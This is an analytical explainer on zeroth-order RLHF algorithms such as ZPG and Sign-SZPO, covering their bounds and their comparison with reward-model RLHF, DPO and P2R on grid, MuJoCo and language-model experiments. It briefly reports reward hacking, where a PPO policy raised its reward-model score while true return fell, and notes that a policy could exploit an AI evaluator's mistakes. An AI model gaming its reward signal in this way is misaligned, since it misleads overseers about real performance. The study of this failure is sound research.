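The comparisons again use batches of trajectories, because majority voting on single trajectories ignores the size of each win and can favour the worse policy. In Zhang and Ying's example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability x, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 a fifth of the time and nothing the rest. The second policy is better by x on average, but a perfect judge of single trajectories favours it only if x is above 0.375. For a Bradley-Terry judge, the threshold is 0.277.

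Zhang and Ying call the threshold for a whole problem its distinguishability. It is roughly the smallest difference in value above which the better of any two policies always wins the expected vote. (They write "maximum" in their definition, but the proof requires the smallest such difference.) They prove that the distinguishability is at most of order H/√B, up to logarithms.

Whether single trajectories are enough also depends on the link, the function that converts a reward gap into a chance of winning. They are enough if this chance rises linearly with the gap, because the average vote then depends only on the average gap. A judge who is very sensitive to small gaps gives clearer majorities but is more easily misled by a policy that usually wins narrowly and occasionally loses badly.

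Sign-SZPO's guarantee bounds the expected length of the gradient, not its square, by

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √(H/√B)),

up to constants and logarithms. Here σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero, which is 1/4 for the standard Bradley-Terry model. The terms come from the finite number of updates, the finite number of votes and the limit on distinguishability. For a fixed B the last term stays the same however many updates and votes there are, so the theorem guarantees a nearly stationary policy only if the batches are large. As with ZPG, μ must be moderate, but here the reason is that two policies closer in value than the threshold cannot be told apart reliably.

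The bounds for the two algorithms can be compared at the same tolerance. A squared gradient length of 0.1 corresponds to a length of 0.32. With d = 100 and H = 20, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the steepness of the links, the requirements are:

| | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Comparisons per update | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Evaluators per comparison | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
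| Trajectories on each side | 1 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Total votes | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total trajectories | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer votes, and its bound has no factor like e^H, because the bound depends on the link function mainly through its slope at zero. But for each vote, an evaluator would have to compare two batches of 400 million trajectories, which no person could do.

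*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, April 2026) adapts Sign-SZPO to groups of small devices that train one policy together. In its algorithm, Par-S²ZPO, each device perturbs its own block of parameters in a direction whose entries are each +1 or −1, then reports the majority vote of its local evaluators as a single bit. If the gradient is spread evenly across the blocks, the paper's bound on the total number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of devices.

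## How do the algorithms compare with reward-model RLHF and DPO?

In problems with random transitions, Zhang and Ying's algorithms have a theoretical advantage over DPO, but not over reward-model RLHF, which can also handle randomness. In Zhang and Ying's own simulations, the algorithms achieved the highest returns, but the conditions put the reward model at a disadvantage.

### Why DPO needs predictable transitions

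DPO's formula links the reward of a single action to the optimal policy. In a longer episode, an action also matters because of the state it leads to. Let V(s) be the best value obtainable from state s onwards, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The optimal policy then satisfies

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + E[V(next state)] − V(s).

Solving this for the reward at each step and adding up the steps gives the identity behind *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024):

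total reward = β Σ log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(first state) + Σ (V(next state) − E[V(next state)]).

DPO calculates only the log-ratios, leaving out V(first state) and the last sum. Leaving out V(first state) does no harm when two trajectories start from the same state, because it cancels. The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the states reached were than expected. Every term in it is zero if there is no randomness, since the next state is always the expected one, but DPO is wrong to leave it out when there is randomness.

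In the rare-reward example, action 1 is better on average, but Bradley-Terry evaluators give it only 44 per cent of their votes because it usually leads to the state worth 0.5 rather than the one worth 10. DPO fits those votes using the actions alone, so its best estimate of the reward gap is ln(0.44/0.56), or −0.24, when the true gap is +0.45. Even with unlimited data, it would shift probability towards the worse action. A reward model that scores the states could learn the differences between their rewards of 10, 0.5 and 1 from the same votes, and PPO would then choose action 1.

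Text generation avoids the problem because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. *Building Math Agents* extends DPO to models that call outside tools while solving maths problems, assuming that the history determines each tool's output. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also assumes deterministic transitions in its multi-step version of DPO. A long conversation with a person doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can predict the person's replies exactly.

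### Inferring rewards can also be efficient

Algorithms that use a reward model can also have guarantees. Wang, Liu and Jin proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that an algorithm can infer rewards from comparisons and still learn efficiently when transitions are random.

P2R (Preference-to-Reward) supplies rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps every reward function that fits the evaluators' votes so far. When the learner needs a reward for a trajectory, P2R checks whether these functions give roughly the same reward difference between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, P2R returns that difference without consulting the evaluators. Otherwise, the evaluators compare the two trajectories many times. P2R applies the inverse link to the vote share, as ZPG does, then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

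The learner finds a nearly optimal policy in as many episodes as it would need with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward function may be, not on how long training lasts. Wang and colleagues contrast this with asking evaluators about every sample, where the human workload grows with training and training must pause for answers. ZPG and Sign-SZPO have both drawbacks.

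P2R also makes demanding assumptions, namely a known link function and a known class of reward functions that contains the true one. It has to keep track of every function in the class that fits the data, which would be hard with neural networks. The number of comparisons it needs grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. For Bradley-Terry evaluators and gaps of up to 20 points, 1/α² is about 2 × 10¹⁷, the same factor that the steep inverse link adds to ZPG's bound. If evaluators instead judge single steps worth between 0 and 1, 1/α² is only about 26.

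Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is unknown, even with only two candidates for it. It can also be impossible if the evaluator always picks the better trajectory. In the rare-reward example, lowering the rare reward from 10 to 2 would not change such an evaluator's votes, but it would lower action 1's average from 1.45 to 0.65 and make action 1 the worse choice. BSAD and Sign-SZPO avoid this problem by having evaluators compare batches.

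The table below gives the theoretical results, omitting constants and logarithms. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi, Song and colleagues proved the guarantee for reward models and DPO on one-step problems. The P2R figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who give the same figure for Q-learning with true rewards.

| Method | Setting | Link function | Guarantee | Data cost |
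|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Any | Known, usually Bradley-Terry | Best penalised policy, given unlimited data and flexible enough networks | One set of comparisons, sometimes refreshed |
| DPO | One step, or deterministic transitions | Bradley-Terry | Best penalised policy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network | One set of comparisons |
| P2R with Q-learning | Finite | Known | Nearly optimal policy | H⁴SA/ε² episodes, plus a separate number of comparisons |
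| BSAD | Finite | Step function on batch averages | Exact optimal policy | SA³H³R²/(Δ²p²) episodes |
| ZPG and ZBCPG | Parameterised policy | Known | Stationary policy | d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes |
| Sign-SZPO | Parameterised policy | Unknown but symmetric | Stationary policy | d³H/ε⁶ votes, each on two batches of d²H²/ε⁴ trajectories |

The algorithms' complexities are not directly comparable, because ε is a gap in value for P2R, the squared length of the gradient for ZPG, and the length of the gradient for Sign-SZPO.

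### The windy grid

Zhang and Ying compared ZPG and ZBCPG with three other methods on the windy 5 by 5 grid. Each square had a 50% chance of holding a reward, drawn from a standard normal distribution, so some rewards were negative. ZPG and ZBCPG made 1,000 updates, each using 1,000 pairs of trajectories, and 1,000 simulated evaluators judged every pair.

The rivals were PPO with a reward model, DPO, and online DPO, which gathers fresh comparisons and replaces the fixed reference policy with the current one. In one test the evaluators followed the Bradley-Terry model. In two others they followed the Weibull model, whose formula ZPG and ZBCPG received while the rivals went on assuming Bradley-Terry. These are the average returns of the final policies:

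| Method | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 evaluators | Weibull, 1,000 evaluators | Weibull, smaller panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

Each value has a margin of 0.08 to 0.10. The smaller panel had 100 evaluators according to the paper's text and results table, but 200 according to a figure caption.

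Under Bradley-Terry, the intervals for ZPG, ZBCPG and PPO overlap. They also seem to cover only repeated runs of the finished policies, not repeated training, and results may vary widely between training runs. ZBCPG's return rose from 1.90 to 2.16 when the panel shrank. Fewer evaluators can't make its estimates more accurate, so the rise of 0.26 is presumably chance, and it is larger than ZPG's lead of 0.14 over PPO under Bradley-Terry.

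The reward model was trained on 500,000 pairs of trajectories, all from the initial random policy, with no new comparisons added later. PPO therefore used as many trajectories as ZPG but half as many votes. Zhang and Ying attribute PPO's lower return partly to an inaccurate reward model. But on such a small grid, a random robot reaches every square often, and 500 million votes should be enough to work out the rewards, so the training procedure may matter more. The three competing algorithms also had a penalty for departing from a reference policy, with weight 0.1, which ZPG and ZBCPG lacked. The penalty can only lower their scores on a test that measures reward alone, although Zhang and Ying suspect that its absence made their own algorithms less stable during training.

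Zhang and Ying offer two explanations for DPO's very poor result: its loss is wrong when transitions are random, and the penalty keeps it close to a poor reference policy. Online DPO uses the same loss and was tested with the same wind, but it finished only 0.23 behind ZPG. Its implementation differed from DPO's mainly in the reference policy, so the fixed reference probably explains most of DPO's deficit. DPO's result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of random transitions.

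Zhang and Ying also tested ZBCPG with its parameters and its panel of 1,000 evaluators split among several machines working in parallel. With more machines, the policy improved faster but settled at a lower return, because each machine had fewer evaluators and so its estimates were more biased.

### Simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a one-legged jumper. Every method started from the same policy, a network with about 6,000 parameters that had learned to imitate 30 expert trajectories. Training consisted of 1,000 updates, each using one pair of trajectories. Zhang and Ying repeated the training with 50 random seeds, which makes these results much more reliable than those from the grid.

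"One pair" understates the feedback, because 101 simulated evaluators judged each pair. On HalfCheetah, a single logistic evaluator would choose a trajectory with a 100-point lead 57 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 would choose it about 93 per cent of the time.

The evaluators' link function was logistic in one test and linear in the other, but the methods that need a link function used a logistic one in both. The fifth method, an evolution strategy, randomly perturbs the policy and keeps the version the evaluators prefer.

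| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |
| ZPG | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| Online DPO | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |

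ZPG and Sign-SZPO perform much better than the other methods on both tasks. With linear evaluators, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Sign-SZPO's smaller losses support the case for not relying on a link function, although its lead over ZPG is clear only on HalfCheetah, because the intervals on Hopper overlap slightly.

PPO finished with a worse policy than it started with, even when the link function was right. Zhang and Ying call this reward hacking, because the policy's score from the reward model kept rising while its true return fell. That is a reasonable reading, but the reward model had very little training data. It received half of the trajectory budget, or about 500 pairs, from which to learn how to score each step of 1,000-step episodes. Those trajectories came from the early policy, and the reward model received no new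 comparisons as the policy changed.

The budget counted trajectories as well as votes. This removes the main benefit of a reward model, which is to save human work. If simulating trajectories is much easier than collecting human votes, a fairer test would fix the number of votes and let PPO run for as long as necessary.

The experiment also does not test the problem that random transitions cause for DPO. Zhang and Ying describe the transitions in these tasks as mainly deterministic, and they give this as the reason one pair per update was enough. Online DPO's low returns must therefore have another cause.

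Zhang and Ying's appendix includes a test on a grid where each action has a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. With Bradley-Terry evaluators, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best of the other methods. With linear evaluators, PPO and DPO did much worse than they had with Bradley-Terry evaluators, and ZPG reached a return similar to Sign-SZPO's, but more slowly. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Sign-SZPO improved faster when it had up to 64 pairs per update instead of one.

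### Evidence from language models

The main experiments in all three papers use small simulated tasks, so evidence about language models has to come from related methods.

Shi and colleagues compare reward-model RLHF with DPO. With unlimited data, which method does better depends on which network is too limited. If the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best fits the votes, which may have a lower value. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

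With limited data, reward models have another advantage. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the first token's reward. With n comparisons, the error of reward learning shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. Reaching the faster rate requires searching for the few relevant features, which is computationally hard when d is large. The practical alternative has an error bound no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies.

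Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) followed the predicted pattern. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. As they cut the training data from 9,000 comparisons towards 1,000, reward learning became better than DPO at predicting preferences. These are small tests with three seeds each, but they cite larger studies with similar results, including some on Llama models.

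ZPG would avoid both problems that limited networks cause, because it has no reward model that could be too limited and it tries to increase the true value among the policies its network can represent. The results for limited data are less encouraging, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to many other answers, while ZPG uses each comparison only once.

The closest language-model experiment is ZOPrO, from *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025). ZOPrO trains Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, by perturbing its parameters and observing whether its answers improve. Unlike ZPG, it uses a reward model to score the answers, and it updates that reward model after each round of training. It also narrows the search by favouring the direction of the previous round's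 policy update.

Galatolo and colleagues compared one round of ZOPrO with PPO and with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method. On a conversation task, ZOPrO raised the average reward by 0.25 in 80 minutes. RLOO raised it by 0.5 in five hours, and PPO lowered it by 0.4. ZOPrO also came second on summarisation and translation, and it used 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 18 for the others. The scores came from the reward model, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

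These results suggest that zeroth-order training can work on a language model when scores are easy to obtain. Human votes are harder to collect. Galatolo and colleagues dismiss the methods in the ZPG paper as impractical because of "extreme convergence issues", but do not include those methods in their comparison.

Zhang and Ying respond to this kind of doubt by arguing that bounds which grow with the number of parameters describe the worst case. Fine-tuning often works when it changes only a small part of a model, so the number of parameters that matter may be much lower than the total. They leave tests on language models to future work. They also suggest using AI evaluators to reduce the human labour of voting. But an AI evaluator would stand in for human preferences, as a reward model does, and the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.
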